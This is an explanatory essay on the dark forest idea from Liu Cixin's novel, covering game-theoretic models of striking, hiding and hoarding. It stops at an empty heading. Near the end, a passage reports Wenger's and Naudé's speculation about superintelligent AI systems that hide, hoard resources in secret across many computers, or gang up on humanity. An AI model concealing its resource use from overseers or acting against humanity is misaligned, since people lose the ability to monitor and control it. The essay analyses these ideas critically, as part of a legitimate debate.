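# The dark forest idea: must agents that compete for scarce resources take all they can?

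## What does the dark forest idea say?

The dark forest idea is the claim that agents that want to survive, share finite resources and cannot trust one another will hide, and will destroy any other agent they find. An agent is anything that makes choices in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, a state or some computer programs. The name comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin. The agents in the novel are civilizations around distant stars, and the idea could explain why nobody on Earth has heard from any of them.

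Readers often draw a wider conclusion from the same premises than the novel does. They reason that if matter is finite and rivals are dangerous, any capable agent has to take what it can before another does. A resource hog is an agent that takes every resource it can reach, whatever this does to others or to the supply. Restraint means taking or destroying less than one could. An agent might show restraint because of its values, out of fear, under an agreement, because it has enough, or because taking more isn't worth the effort. The question is whether scarcity and competition force every capable agent to become a resource hog.

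### The argument of the novel

Liu (2015) sets out the premises in *The Dark Forest, Prologue*. At her daughter's grave, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie meets Luo Ji, a former astronomer, and suggests that he start a new science of "cosmic sociology". She tells him to assume that there are about as many civilizations as detectable stars. They are so far apart that their internal complexity can't be seen, so a theorist can treat them as points and study them mathematically. She then gives him two axioms. The first is that "survival is the primary need of civilization". The second is that civilization "continuously grows and expands, but the total matter in the universe remains constant". She adds that he will need two more concepts to derive a picture of the universe from these axioms, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, but she leaves without explaining either.

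Luo Ji works out the rest much later in the book, starting with growth. A civilization that used one part in a hundred quintillion of all matter and grew by 1 percent a year would need the whole supply in about 4,600 years. No real civilization could keep that up, since it cannot reach new matter faster than light travels, but any steady growth eventually meets a fixed limit. So civilizations that keep growing end up as rivals.

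The dark forest idea holds that civilizations cannot trade or agree on a border, as other rivals can, because of a "chain of suspicion". Zhang (2024) describes this chain in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*, an essay on the politics of Liu's trilogy. Civilization A cannot tell whether civilization B is benevolent or malicious. Nor can A tell whether B thinks A is benevolent, or whether B thinks A thinks B is benevolent, and so on indefinitely. Even two peaceful civilizations would remain suspicious, because each has to worry about what the other fears.

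Suspicion alone might justify only keeping watch, especially when the other side is weak. But in a technological explosion, a backward civilization may advance rapidly, so a stronger one has to treat it as a "potential ticking time bomb", as Discover's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism* puts it. Distance makes this worse because news from another star is years old when it arrives, and a neighbour that was harmless when the light set out may not be any more.

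Luo Ji's conclusion is the image that gave the book its title. In the passage, which LitCharts' *Dark Forest Theory Term Analysis* reproduces, every civilization is an armed hunter moving silently through the trees, and when he finds other life, "there's only one thing he can do: open fire and eliminate them". This applies whether he has found another hunter or an infant, because the infant may grow up.

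The novel is less bleak than this passage. Luo Ji uses his own theory to hold off an invasion by the Trisolarans, a far more advanced species, by threatening to broadcast the position of their world, which would also expose Earth. The threat works for a time, so at least one civilization in the story refrains from attacking. Liu also didn't apply the argument to life on Earth. In a postscript that Discover quotes, he asks readers to build trust among the peoples of Earth and keep their suspicion for anything outside the solar system. Many readers have applied the argument to life on Earth anyway. Zhang describes Chinese social media users who cite the theory as a self-evident truth about society and about relations between China and the United States.

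### Older versions

Luo Ji's theory is meant to solve the Fermi paradox. If travel between the stars is possible even at modest speeds, spacefaring species or their machines should have spread through the whole Galaxy by now, but nobody has found a trace of them.

The astronomer and novelist David Brin surveyed the proposed explanations in *The Great Silence* (1983), a generation before Liu, and the paper's title gave the puzzle another name. One candidate was a scenario of "deadly probes", self-copying machines that roam the Galaxy and kill whatever they find. In *Xenology*, Brin connects it with the Berserkers of the science fiction writer Fred Saberhagen and imagines that some civilization might release such machines by accident. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) pairs the dark forest and berserker scenarios as two strategies against the same danger.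 In the dark forest the other civilizations are alive and keeping quiet, while in the berserker scenario probes have already destroyed them. The forest image also has forerunners in fiction, and *Where to Search For Life* (2026) lists Leinster in 1945, Renmore in 1976 and Bear in 1987. Liu's version needs less ill will than the berserker scenario, in which one reckless builder of probes is enough to empty a galaxy, because Liu's hunters may shoot even if they are all decent.

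That thought is much older than science fiction. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked how people would live with no common power over them, which philosophers call the state of nature. He expected a war of everyone against everyone, even without assuming that people are wicked. He argued that someone content to live within modest bounds cannot count on his neighbours to do the same, so he has to increase his own power by attacking others just to survive. This goes further than Luo Ji's argument because it makes fear a reason to take things as well as to kill. Hobbes also assumed that people are roughly equal, since the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Liu's civilizations are wildly unequal, but the strong still have reason to fear the weak because a technological explosion could quickly make a weak civilization dangerous.

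In *A Game of Stars* (2018), the philosophers Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis treat first contact with another civilization as a "Hobbesian trap". Jebari and Asker, in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024), describe such a trap as a situation in which mutual distrust leads to mutual destruction.

In modern political science, the dark forest idea most closely resembles realism, the school that explains how states act by their need for security in the absence of a world government. Zhang finds "striking similarities" with Kenneth Waltz's neorealism. Both start from survival as the highest need and from permanent uncertainty about what others intend, and both leave out what goes on inside each state or civilization. Luo Ji says of his civilizations, "They're all identical." Realists speak of a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe, and Zhang calls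 the dark forest a more extreme version of it. Unlike the civilizations in the dark forest, states can watch one another and talk daily, and few could wipe out a rival without warning. Neorealists such as Waltz also regard mutual deterrence as a source of stability, whereas the dark forest idea calls for shooting on sight.

### Three claims that people run together

The phrase "dark forest" now covers three claims: that agents must hide, that they must strike whatever they find, and that they must take everything they can reach. Luo Ji argues only for the first two.

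Any one of these is easy to imagine without the others. A civilization with no weapons might hide and never strike. Another might strike without being greedy. According to *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018), the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman answered a 1981 argument by the physicist Frank Tipler by suggesting that intelligent species would give up uncontrolled growth, then try to destroy any life that did not accept the same limits. The 2018 paper itself proposes a species that takes everything without hunting anyone. The first species to reach the stars expands over all the rest without noticing them, much as a construction crew flattens an anthill. Taking more may even make hiding harder, since large works are easier to see from afar than small ones.

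The novel relies on its second axiom instead of arguing that civilizations must take all they can. Ye Wenjie asks Luo Ji to assume that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter stays fixed, but the axiom includes no reason why they have to grow. A civilization that stopped growing at some size would never run into the limit on matter. Growth alone wouldn't require a civilization to take everything either, since it could expand into empty space for a very long time and leave every inhabited system alone.

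The first axiom gives only limited support to the claim that a civilization must take all it can. In *Dark Forest Theory* (2026), a formal reconstruction of the argument, Changkun Ou reads the axiom as a strict ranking in which a civilization prefers any outcome where it survives to any outcome where it does not, whatever else differs between them. On that reading, survival comes before resources, so a civilization should take more territory if that makes it safer and less if more territory would attract attacks.

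One episode comes close to the wider claim. After Earth's fleet loses its great battle, five warships, each with about 2,000 people aboard, flee into deep space, and their commanders conclude that they must attack one another to have the best chance of survival. Supplies are scarce, and the survivors live off what the dead leave behind. These crews do have to take everything to stay alive, but that is because they face a shortage now. The finite amount of matter in the universe doesn't imply such a shortage, since a resource can be finite and still be more than anyone present needs.

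The claim that agents "must" take all they can is also stronger than the claim that they usually will. "Every capable agent must take all it can" means that restraint is incompatible with survival, so a single agent that holds back and lasts is enough to refute it. "Capable agents will usually take all they can" is a claim about frequency, so exceptions don't refute it, and only evidence about actual agents and their circumstances can settle it. A separate question is whether an agent could take less and still be safe. Even an agent that could do so might not, just as many rich people still want more money. Luo Ji speaks in terms of "must", but Liu, writing in his own voice in the postscript, claims only that suspicion is "the most responsible path" for a fragile civilization, which is advice about risk. Ou shows that the two axioms alone don't establish the "must", since two civilizations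 able to verify each other's intentions could satisfy both axioms and live in peace.

### The games behind the argument

Disputes over the dark forest soon become disputes about payoffs. Many of them can be described with two small games from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's. The numbers are only illustrations, but their order matters and, later on, so does their size.

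The prisoner's dilemma is the hog's best case. Two agents can each hold back or grab.

| | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A grabs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by grabbing and 3 by holding back. If B grabs, A gets 1 by grabbing and nothing by holding back. Grabbing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both grab and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual grabbing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Goodwill does not help unless it is strong enough to change these payoffs.

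The result can change if the two agents play repeatedly with no known last round. Suppose each agent holds back until the other grabs, and then grabs in every later round. An agent's best choice then depends on its discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to a payoff one round later compared with the same payoff now. Holding back throughout is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Grabbing at once brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. Ou gives the general threshold as (g − w)/(g − p), where w is the payoff per round when both hold back, g is the payoff from grabbing while the other holds back, and p is the payoff when both grab.

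Distance makes this kind of peace harder to sustain. Civilizations 50 light-years apart need at least a century for one exchange of messages. If they discount the future by 1 percent a year, a payoff one exchange away has a weight of about 0.37, which is too low for the threat of retaliation to restrain them. At 0.1 percent a year, the weight is about 0.90, which is more than enough. So patience can make up for distance, at least where the offence is grabbing. Striking is harder to deter with this threat because the victim must survive to retaliate.

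The stag hunt is named after a story in Rousseau, in which hunters can bring down a stag together or leave the others to catch a hare. In the version below, striking replaces leaving to catch the hare.

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does best to match what B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and 3 by striking. If B strikes, A gets 2 by striking and 0 by holding back. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both strike, and both sides prefer the first. In a symmetric game like this one, an action is risk-dominant if it does better when the other side is equally likely to take either action. Striking is risk-dominant here because it then yields 2.5 on average, while holding back yields 2. A should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that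 B will. This is the chain of suspicion, in which each side may start a war that neither wants because it is not sure enough that the other will hold back.

But this result depends on the payoff of 3 for striking a peaceful neighbour. If such attacks often fail and bring a counterattack, the payoff might be only 1. Then, if B is equally likely to strike or hold back, striking averages 1.5 and holding back still averages 2, and A needs to be only 40 percent sure that B will hold back to do the same. Dam (2026) compares sixteen analyses of first contact in *First Attack, Final Offensive* and finds that they reach different answers about whether to strike. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis use a two-player game from the Cold War in which war is risk-dominant, whereas Ou's reconstruction yields a stag hunt in which striking is the safer action only if strikes succeed often enough.

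## Does fear of a rival make it rational to strike first?

Ou's reconstruction gives a figure for how often strikes must succeed before striking becomes the safer action. He published it on his personal website, without peer review, and revised it in September 2026. He checked the formal claims with Lean, a program that verifies that theorems follow from their assumptions. As Ou points out, Lean can't confirm that those assumptions fit any real civilization.

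In this narrow case, two civilizations have located each other, nobody else acts, and each has to decide whether to strike or wait.

### What the axioms leave out

Since the novel's two axioms are compatible with peace, Ou adds five conditions to get from them to the dark forest.

| Condition | What Ou assumes | What would weaken the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | No outside power can enforce an agreement | An enforcer that punishes attackers |
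| Unverifiable intentions | Messages reveal nothing about whether the sender is hostile | A way to check the other side's goodwill |
| Delay | Messages cannot travel faster than light | Contact frequent enough to reward restraint |
| Technological explosion | A weak civilization may become dangerous before anyone can check on it again | Slow, predictable technological growth |
| First-strike advantage | In some circumstances, striking first improves the attacker's chance of survival | Defences that almost always hold |

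Hobbes thought that people could escape the state of nature by handing power to a sovereign. Agents cannot do this when anarchy, unverifiable intentions and delay are combined. Assuming that the first to strike has an advantage comes close to assuming that striking first is rational, so the interesting question is how wide a range of circumstances makes striking first worthwhile.

The condition on intentions can hold even if civilizations can talk to each other. A hostile civilization would claim to be peaceful just as a peaceful one would, so the listener learns nothing from the claim. Actions might be more informative. Ou considers a signal that would make a peaceful sender lose no more than it gains from the other side's trust, and a hostile sender lose at least as much as it gains. Only peaceful civilizations would then have reason to send it. He suggests irreversible disarmament as one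 candidate, but leaves open whether any such signal would work between the stars.

Technological explosion matters because it adds to the base threat π, the probability that the other side will attack whatever one does. Let p be the probability that the other civilization is hostile already, and γ the probability that a harmless one turns into a lethal threat before anyone can check on it again. Then

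π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ).

If p is 0.02 and γ is 0.08, π is about 0.1, and most of the danger comes from civilizations that are harmless today. Ou acknowledges assuming here that a civilization able to destroy another will also be willing to.

The size of γ depends on how erratic technological growth is. Ou treats growth as exponential with a random term in the exponent. If that term has mean zero and standard deviation σ, γ is at most σ²/c², where c is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the lethal level of capability to the level the other side is expected to reach. Suppose a civilization is expected to reach one hundredth of the lethal level. The chance that it becomes lethal anyway is at most about 1 percent if σ is 0.5, and at most about 19 percent if σ is 2. Ou notes that human technology has sped up at times but has never instantly jumped by orders of magnitude, though one civilization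 is a very small sample.

### The threshold for striking

Suppose a strike destroys its target with probability q, the same for both sides. A failed strike reveals the attacker, and the target then strikes back with the same chance of success. A side loses M, which is very large, if it goes extinct, and K if it launches a strike. Let r be the probability that the other side strikes.

A civilization that waits dies if the other side strikes and succeeds, so its expected loss is rqM. A civilization that strikes first dies if its own strike fails and the reply succeeds, so its expected loss is (1 − q)qM, plus the cost K. Striking is better when

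rqM > (1 − q)qM + K.

Dividing both sides by qM gives Ou's threshold:

r > 1 − q + K/(qM).

When M is very large, the last term almost vanishes and the threshold is about 1 − q. The threshold never falls below 1 − q, however large M gets, because attacking also carries a risk of extinction and M therefore counts against both choices. People who argue that even a tiny risk of extinction justifies an attack often leave out this second risk. A civilization whose strikes succeed 70 percent of the time should strike first only if it thinks the other side is more than 30 percent likely to do so.

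That chance depends on whether peaceful civilizations also strike, because they face the same choice. With π = 0.1, r is 0.1 if only hostile civilizations strike and 1 if everyone does. If a peaceful civilization is equally likely to strike or wait, r is 0.55. The table shows the probability of extinction in each case when K is negligible.

| | Wait, q = 0.7 | Strike, q = 0.7 | Wait, q = 0.3 | Strike, q = 0.3 |
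|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only hostile civilizations strike (r = 0.1)** | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| **Peaceful ones are equally likely to strike or wait (r = 0.55)** | 0.385 | 0.21 | 0.165 | 0.21 |
| **Everyone strikes (r = 1)** | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

(The risk from striking is 0.21 in both cases because 0.3 × 0.7 is the same as 0.7 × 0.3.)

For both values of q, waiting is safer if peaceful civilizations wait, and striking is safer if they strike. This makes the game a stag hunt with two equilibria. In the middle row, which is the test for risk dominance, striking is safer when q is 0.7 and waiting is safer when q is 0.3.

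The dividing line follows from the threshold. If a peaceful civilization is equally likely to strike or wait, then r is π + (1 − π)/2, which equals (1 + π)/2. For large M, striking is better when this exceeds 1 − q, that is, when

q > (1 − π)/2.

With π = 0.1 the boundary is 0.45. There is a second boundary at q = 1 − π, or 0.9 in this example. Above it, the danger from hostile civilizations alone is enough to justify striking, so mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

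The lower boundary hardly depends on how many civilizations are hostile. If π were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the boundary would be 0.49, and it never rises above 0.5. So where strikes succeed more than half the time, two peaceful civilizations that have no idea what to expect of each other are safer striking, even if hostile ones are very rare. This supports Liu's idea that decent hunters might shoot each other.

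The energy a strike takes and the risk of punishment can change the answer. Ou notes that a strike across interstellar space might take so much energy that K is no longer negligible. If K were a tenth of M, the threshold at q = 0.7 would rise from 0.30 to about 0.44. At q = 0.3 it would rise above 1, so striking first would not be justified even if the rival were certain to attack. Punishment could also make waiting the better choice. Striking first lowers a civilization's risk by at most q², which is 0.49 at q = 0.7 (the drop from 0.70 to 0.21 in the bottom row), so an authority that destroyed attackers with a probability of 0.49 would be enough.

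The payoffs also favour the striker. In Ou's formula, a striker faces the same risk whether or not the other side strikes too, as if the striker's own shot always landed first, which can't be true for both sides. If each civilization had an even chance of landing the first shot when both chose to strike, the boundary at π = 0.1 would rise from 0.45 to about 0.62. If both shots were already in flight, as could easily happen over interstellar distances, neither would protect the civilization that fired it. Fear is therefore a reason to strike only if the strike can prevent an attack that hasn't begun.

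Cold War theorists worked on this problem long before Liu wrote his novel. Ou traces the mechanism to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which Thomas Schelling called it "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". He also cites Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), part of a literature on how the dilemma's severity depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage. In Ou's model, q measures that advantage. Two civilizations could therefore become safer without trusting each other more. If both spread out over several planets, for example, a single strike would be less likely to destroy either one, so q would fall and waiting might become the safer choice.

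### Why suspicion stops short of certainty

Luo Ji's chain of suspicion seems to promise a stronger result, with fear growing at every step until each side is sure that the other will strike. Ou made this argument himself in an earlier version of his page, using the recurrence

r₀ = π, rₙ₊₁ = π + (1 − π)rₙ.

The other side strikes if it is hostile, and if it is peaceful, it strikes with a probability equal to the current level of fear. With π = 0.1, r rises from 0.1 to 0.19 to 0.271, passes 0.9 after 21 steps and keeps rising towards 1. For any π above zero, r approaches 1 in the same way.

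The algebra is correct, but it treats a civilization that sees a 10 percent risk as one that has a 10 percent chance of shooting. A civilization that follows the threshold rule instead waits while its fear is below the threshold and strikes once its fear is above it. Suppose all peaceful civilizations are alike and q is 0.7, so that their threshold is 0.3. At r = 0.1 none of them strikes. Each knows this about the others, so r stays at 0.1 at every later step. If q were 0.95, the threshold would be 0.05, all of them would strike immediately, and r would jump to 1.

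Civilizations with different thresholds can end up somewhere in between. Suppose half of the peaceful ones strike at any fear above 0.05 and the other half only above 0.8. Then r rises from 0.1 to 0.55 and stays there. If the more cautious half had a threshold of 0.5 instead, a fear of 0.55 would make them strike too, and r would rise to 1. Fear reaches certainty only if, at each level, it makes enough additional civilizations strike to raise it again. Neither the novel's axioms nor Ou's five conditions guarantee this, and Ou withdraws the claim in his revised version.

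The chain stops at 0.1 when q is 0.7, even though striking is risk-dominant for the same numbers, because the two calculations start from different beliefs. The chain starts from the belief that only hostile civilizations will strike, and that belief then sustains itself. The test for risk dominance starts from having no idea what a peaceful neighbour will do. Two civilizations that already expected peace could therefore leave each other alone, but two strangers with the same weapons would strike, and in the dark forest all civilizations are strangers.

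Even a shared expectation of peace may be fragile, because uncertainty about weapons, like uncertainty about motives, can spread doubt. Suppose each civilization has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of q. With π = 0.1, a civilization that puts q above 0.9 strikes whatever it expects a peaceful neighbour to do. One that puts q just below 0.9 also strikes, because its neighbour's estimate may be just above 0.9. The same reasoning then applies to a civilization with a slightly lower estimate, and so on for still lower estimates.

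This unravelling stops at 0.45. A civilization whose estimate is at the point where it would switch from waiting to striking sees an even chance that the other's estimate is higher, because the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way. This puts it in the middle row of the table, where striking is better only if q is above (1 − π)/2. Carlsson and van Damme published the general form of this argument in 1993, and Ou verified the version his game needs. The argument holds exactly if every value of q seemed equally likely beforehand, and approximately for other smooth starting beliefs when the errors are small.

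So small errors push the two sides towards war when q is 0.7 and towards peace when it is 0.3. But the argument works only if each civilization relies on the other to follow the same long line of reasoning, even though the two have never met.

### Doubt about the other side's values

The civilizations in Ou's theorem are equally strong. In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated a strong civilization that has to decide what to do about a weaker one that may overtake it. Being destroyed lowers a civilization's payoff by 1. Attacking doesn't lower a selfish civilization's payoff, but it lowers a "weakly universalist" one's by 0.1, mainly to reflect moral reluctance to destroy others. An attack takes effect at once and always destroys a weaker target within range.

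They also varied how deeply a civilization reasons about its rival. A level 1 civilization assumes that its rival acts at random. A level 2 civilization assumes that its rival is a level 1 reasoner, so it can consider what the rival wants and believes.

The selfish strong civilization attacked every time it saw some chance that the weaker one would overtake it. The weakly universalist strong civilization at level 1 attacked more often the more likely it thought it was to be overtaken. At level 2, it never attacked if it knew that the weaker civilization shared its values. Kuusela and Roy explain that it could foresee that its rival, once ahead, would gain nothing by attacking.

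They then gave the strong civilization a 50 percent belief that its rival was selfish. It now attacked up to 23 percent of the time if it was fairly confident that the rival would overtake it. The confidence intervals were just under 25 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly half. The attacks fit the idea that doubt about a rival's values can lead a fairly decent civilization to strike first, but the simulation gives little evidence of how often this would happen.

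The results are mixed on whether reasoning about other minds makes the trap worse, although the paper's title suggests that it does. When both sides knew each other's values, deeper reasoning removed attacks that simpler reasoning had produced. Kuusela and Roy tested doubt about values only at level 2, so they can't compare levels to see whether deeper reasoning made that doubt more dangerous.

They also conclude that selfish civilizations always create a warlike universe. In longer runs where attacking carried no penalty, the strong civilization attacked on roughly half of its turns. But its rival was usually so weak that the attacks had little to do with fear of what it might become. Attacking brought no gain either, so the strong civilization may have been indifferent to whether it attacked. Attacks became rare once they carried a penalty.

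This matters because the simulation otherwise favours striking first. The stronger side's strikes never fail, so q is 1 and Ou's threshold falls to K/M, which is zero for a selfish civilization and only 0.1 for a weakly universalist one. Strikes also land without delay, so the target has no time to grow stronger before the weapon arrives. If a small moral cost prevents most attacks even under these conditions, the claim that any rational civilization must strike looks doubtful.

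### Other games of first contact

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis worry that messages between civilizations could be misunderstood, as well as dishonest. They rely on an influential view in the philosophy of language that words get their meaning from how people use them in context. Someone can learn an unknown language by watching and interacting with its speakers, but civilizations exchanging signals between stars have no shared context and must wait too long for replies. The two sides therefore can't agree on anything, and fear may drive them to the risk-dominant action and destroy them both. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that interstellar contact is an underestimated existential risk and that spreading the location of another civilization would be dangerous.

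Their point about translation makes Ou's condition on intentions more plausible, but Ou doesn't need it, because a hostile civilization could lie in a language that everyone understands. It is a bigger problem for costly signals, because the other side would still have to understand what it was watching. But failure to communicate explains only why each side is unsure what the other will do. Whether striking is then safer depends on q, and their Cold War game assumes from the start that striking is safer. Jebari and Asker later argued that the presence of many unseen civilizations might prevent the trap.

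Universe Today's *First contact could turn out well for humanity* (2023) covers Steven Firth's more hopeful paper on the trap. According to this account, communication is possible, contact offers strong mutual benefits, and first contact is unlikely to be an existential threat. Ou sets his payoffs so that any gain from cooperation is negligible next to survival. That follows from the novel's first axiom, but people often accept small risks of death for knowledge or money. For a civilization that made similar trade-offs, the possible gains from a peaceful neighbour would be a further reason to wait.

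In *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, Navarro and Pereau (2026) use several games for different parts of Liu's story, including a survival game, a deterrence game and a first contact game. As Dam reports, they also treat the strike as a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants a burdensome job done but would rather someone else did it. A hunter that finds a dangerous civilization might then hold its fire, hoping another will shoot. So even if all the hunters agreed that a civilization had to die, it wouldn't follow that each had to strike it.

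A volunteer's dilemma requires other hunters, but most analyses exclude hunters that nobody has noticed. Dam finds that ten of the sixteen analyses he compared assume that every player is known. These include Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's game, Kuusela and Roy's simulation, and a 2026 Bayesian game by Tan in which the players act on probabilities about what they cannot observe. Ou's theorem makes the same assumption.

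### Where scarcity comes in

The threshold for striking depends on how well strikes work, what the attacker gives up to launch them, how bad extinction is and how likely the other side is to attack. None of these is an amount of resources, and Ou states that the novel's second axiom, on growth and finite matter, never enters his formal model. Two civilizations with the same weapons and the same suspicions would face the same choice even if matter were unlimited.

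Scarcity could still matter indirectly. Ou suggests, without proof, that competition for resources would probably make a harmless civilization more likely to become a threat. The effect could be large. If scarcity raised π from 0.1 to 0.3, the boundary for risk dominance would fall from 0.45 to 0.35. At q = 0.7, π would then equal 1 − q, and any further increase in π would leave mutual striking as the only equilibrium. But this assumes that scarcity makes civilizations hostile, which is a large part of what the dark forest idea was supposed to explain.

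The model also contains no reward for taking anything. A successful strike only makes the attacker safer. A civilization that followed Ou's rule could destroy its neighbour and leave the neighbour's planets untouched. Fear may therefore be a good reason to strike first when strikes usually succeed, but it is no reason to take all the resources one can.

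## Would fear of being seen make agents take less?

In Ou's model of the decision to strike, two civilizations have found each other and nobody else is watching. A real civilization could never rule out unseen agents, meaning third parties that it has not observed but that may observe it and respond. Fear of unseen agents is more relevant to resource use than fear of a known rival is, because using a lot of energy and matter is hard to hide.

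### Why hiding is easier to justify than striking

Ou compares a civilization that reveals itself, for example by broadcasting, with one that hides. Let d be the amount by which revealing itself raises the probability that others detect it, and h the amount by which detection raises its risk of extinction. G is what it would gain from open contact, C is what it pays to hide, and M is again the loss from extinction. In this notation, hiding is better when

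dhM > G + C.

Suppose 10 percent of civilizations are hostile and strikes succeed 70 percent of the time. Even if peaceful civilizations never strike, being detected then adds about 0.07 to the risk of extinction. If broadcasting raises the chance of detection by only one percentage point, it adds 0.0007 to that risk. Hiding is still better if M is more than about 1,430 times G + C, and the novel's survival axiom implies a much larger M.

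This is a weaker condition than the one for striking. Striking carries its own risk of extinction, so it is never worthwhile when fear is below 1 − q. Hiding carries no such risk, so it is always the better choice when M is large enough, whatever peaceful civilizations expect of one another. With a strike success of 0.3, two peaceful strangers are safer leaving each other alone, but detection still adds 0.03 to the risk of extinction because of the hostile minority. Ou concludes that where strikes usually fail, everyone still hides, but peaceful civilizations no longer attack each other.

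Having more neighbours strengthens the case for hiding. If ten civilizations each had an independent 7 percent chance of destroying anyone they detected, a civilization detected by all ten would face a 52 percent risk of being destroyed.

But civilizations may not do what this formula recommends. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *dark forest theories* points out that humanity has sent out radio waves and probes in the hope that aliens would find them. According to National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?*, some civilizations might well hide, but probably not all of them would reach the same fearful conclusion.

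### From silence to smaller consumption

Ou's condition is about broadcasting, but the same comparison works for consumption. Suppose using another resource would be worth G to a civilization but would raise its chance of detection by d. Fear is a reason to leave the resource alone if dhM is greater than G.

Large-scale consumption is likely to raise d because almost all the energy a civilization uses ends up as heat, which it must radiate away. Dam takes a minimal version of this point as a premise: anything able to act takes up space and is not absolutely cold, so others could in principle detect it. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, adds that space is mostly transparent, so a good enough telescope might pick out big structures or machines that give off a lot of energy. A civilization that stops broadcasting but keeps running a huge industry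 can't easily avoid giving off heat.

Fear of being seen gives a civilization a reason to be less visible, but not necessarily to take less. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) contrasts "loud" expansion, with high power and waste heat, with "quiet" expansion by light machines that run only part of the time and leave weak traces. A quiet civilization could claim one star system after another, stockpile cold matter and burn it slowly. Astronomers looking for large alien structures would probably miss it. It would still hoard resources, because fear of discovery gives it no reason to leave any of that matter to others and limits how fast it uses resources much more than how much it ends up holding.

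Growth also makes a civilization harder to destroy. Suppose a small civilization has a 10 percent chance of being discovered and, if discovered, a 7 percent chance of being destroyed. Its overall risk is 0.7 percent. A large civilization that everyone can see is slightly safer if attackers have only a 0.5 percent chance of destroying it. But to become large, a civilization has to pass through a stage in which it is easy to see and still easy to destroy. Fear might keep it small if it could not get through that stage quickly, but a civilization that was already past that stage would not have this reason to stop growing.

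Finally, consuming less only helps if small civilizations are hard to find. Smith thinks very advanced civilizations could inspect every star with telescopes or probes. If they could see a small settlement, a larger one would be in little more danger.

### Superintelligences that stay small

The investor Albert Wenger applied this reasoning to AI in *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a post on his blog Continuations. An ASI (artificial superintelligence) is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any person. Wenger was arguing against Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for building one in a project like the Manhattan Project. He thinks many superintelligences would be safer than one, because each would expect the others to attack it if it tried to dominate. Each might therefore stay dark, which he takes to mean "Not accumulate too many resources". It would keep enough to pursue its goals, but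 not enough to be highly visible. Wenger finds this idea only "somewhat reassuring", and he admits that several superintelligences might gang up on humanity.

Wenger's post combines deterrence and hiding, which call for different behaviour. He starts from mutually assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because each knows the other can retaliate. This works only if rivals know about one another's weapons, so a superintelligence that relied on it would have a reason to build up its strength and show it. One that relied on hiding would have to look weak, but it could do so by spreading itself over many computers that each used a little power. Wenger's argument therefore depends on how well the systems could track one another's total resources. If they could track them only roughly, hoarding in secret would be the better strategy.

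His argument also depends on there being more than one superintelligence. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a "singleton", one superintelligence that dominates the planet. He also suggests that any intelligence from another star would most probably be an AI, so if the universe is a dark forest, alien AIs are a further threat to human survival. In that case, even a singleton with no rival on Earth to restrain it would have somebody to hide from. Naudé offers this as speculation. In 2022 he still regarded existential risk from AI as science fiction, but he wanted economists to study it, including how a civilization might deter a strike.

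### Witnesses to a strike

Striking can also reveal a civilization to others. Ou proves that an attacker's payoff falls as the number of possible witnesses rises. For two strangers whose strikes succeed 70 percent of the time, striking cut the risk of extinction from 0.385 to 0.21. If unseen witnesses added more than 0.175 to the attacker's risk, waiting would be safer.

Janne Korhonen made a similar argument in *MAD with aliens?* (2013), before Liu's novel appeared in English. As Dam reports, Korhonen multiplies the probabilities of four conditions that must all hold for the attacker to escape punishment, including that no undetected civilization retaliates. An attacker that was 95 percent certain of each would still face a 19 percent chance of punishment, since 0.95⁴ is about 0.81. These percentages are hypothetical. A 19 percent risk would deter a civilization that saw little danger in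 waiting, but might not deter one that expected to be attacked.

*The Dark Forest Rule* (Yu 2015) keeps Liu's idea that hunters should stay silent but drops the idea that they should shoot anyone they find. According to Dam, Yu warns that shooting a child may attract more capable hunters, so the safest response to finding someone is to reduce contact with the outside. Yu's revised rule is "the use of concealment to avoid unknown risks".

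Jebari and Asker are more hopeful. They argue that if humanity found a civilization nearby, this would suggest that there are many more it hasn't observed. Since none of them has attacked, some mechanism probably prevents attacks, and both sides could avoid the Hobbesian trap by assuming that the other is unlikely to strike. They don't say what the mechanism is. If would-be attackers fear witnesses, the argument supports peace. But perhaps nobody has attacked Earth because nobody dangerous has noticed it yet, in which case making contact could end that protection. Humanity's survival is also weak evidence, because a destroyed civilization could not consider the question.

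### How much an unseen agent can change

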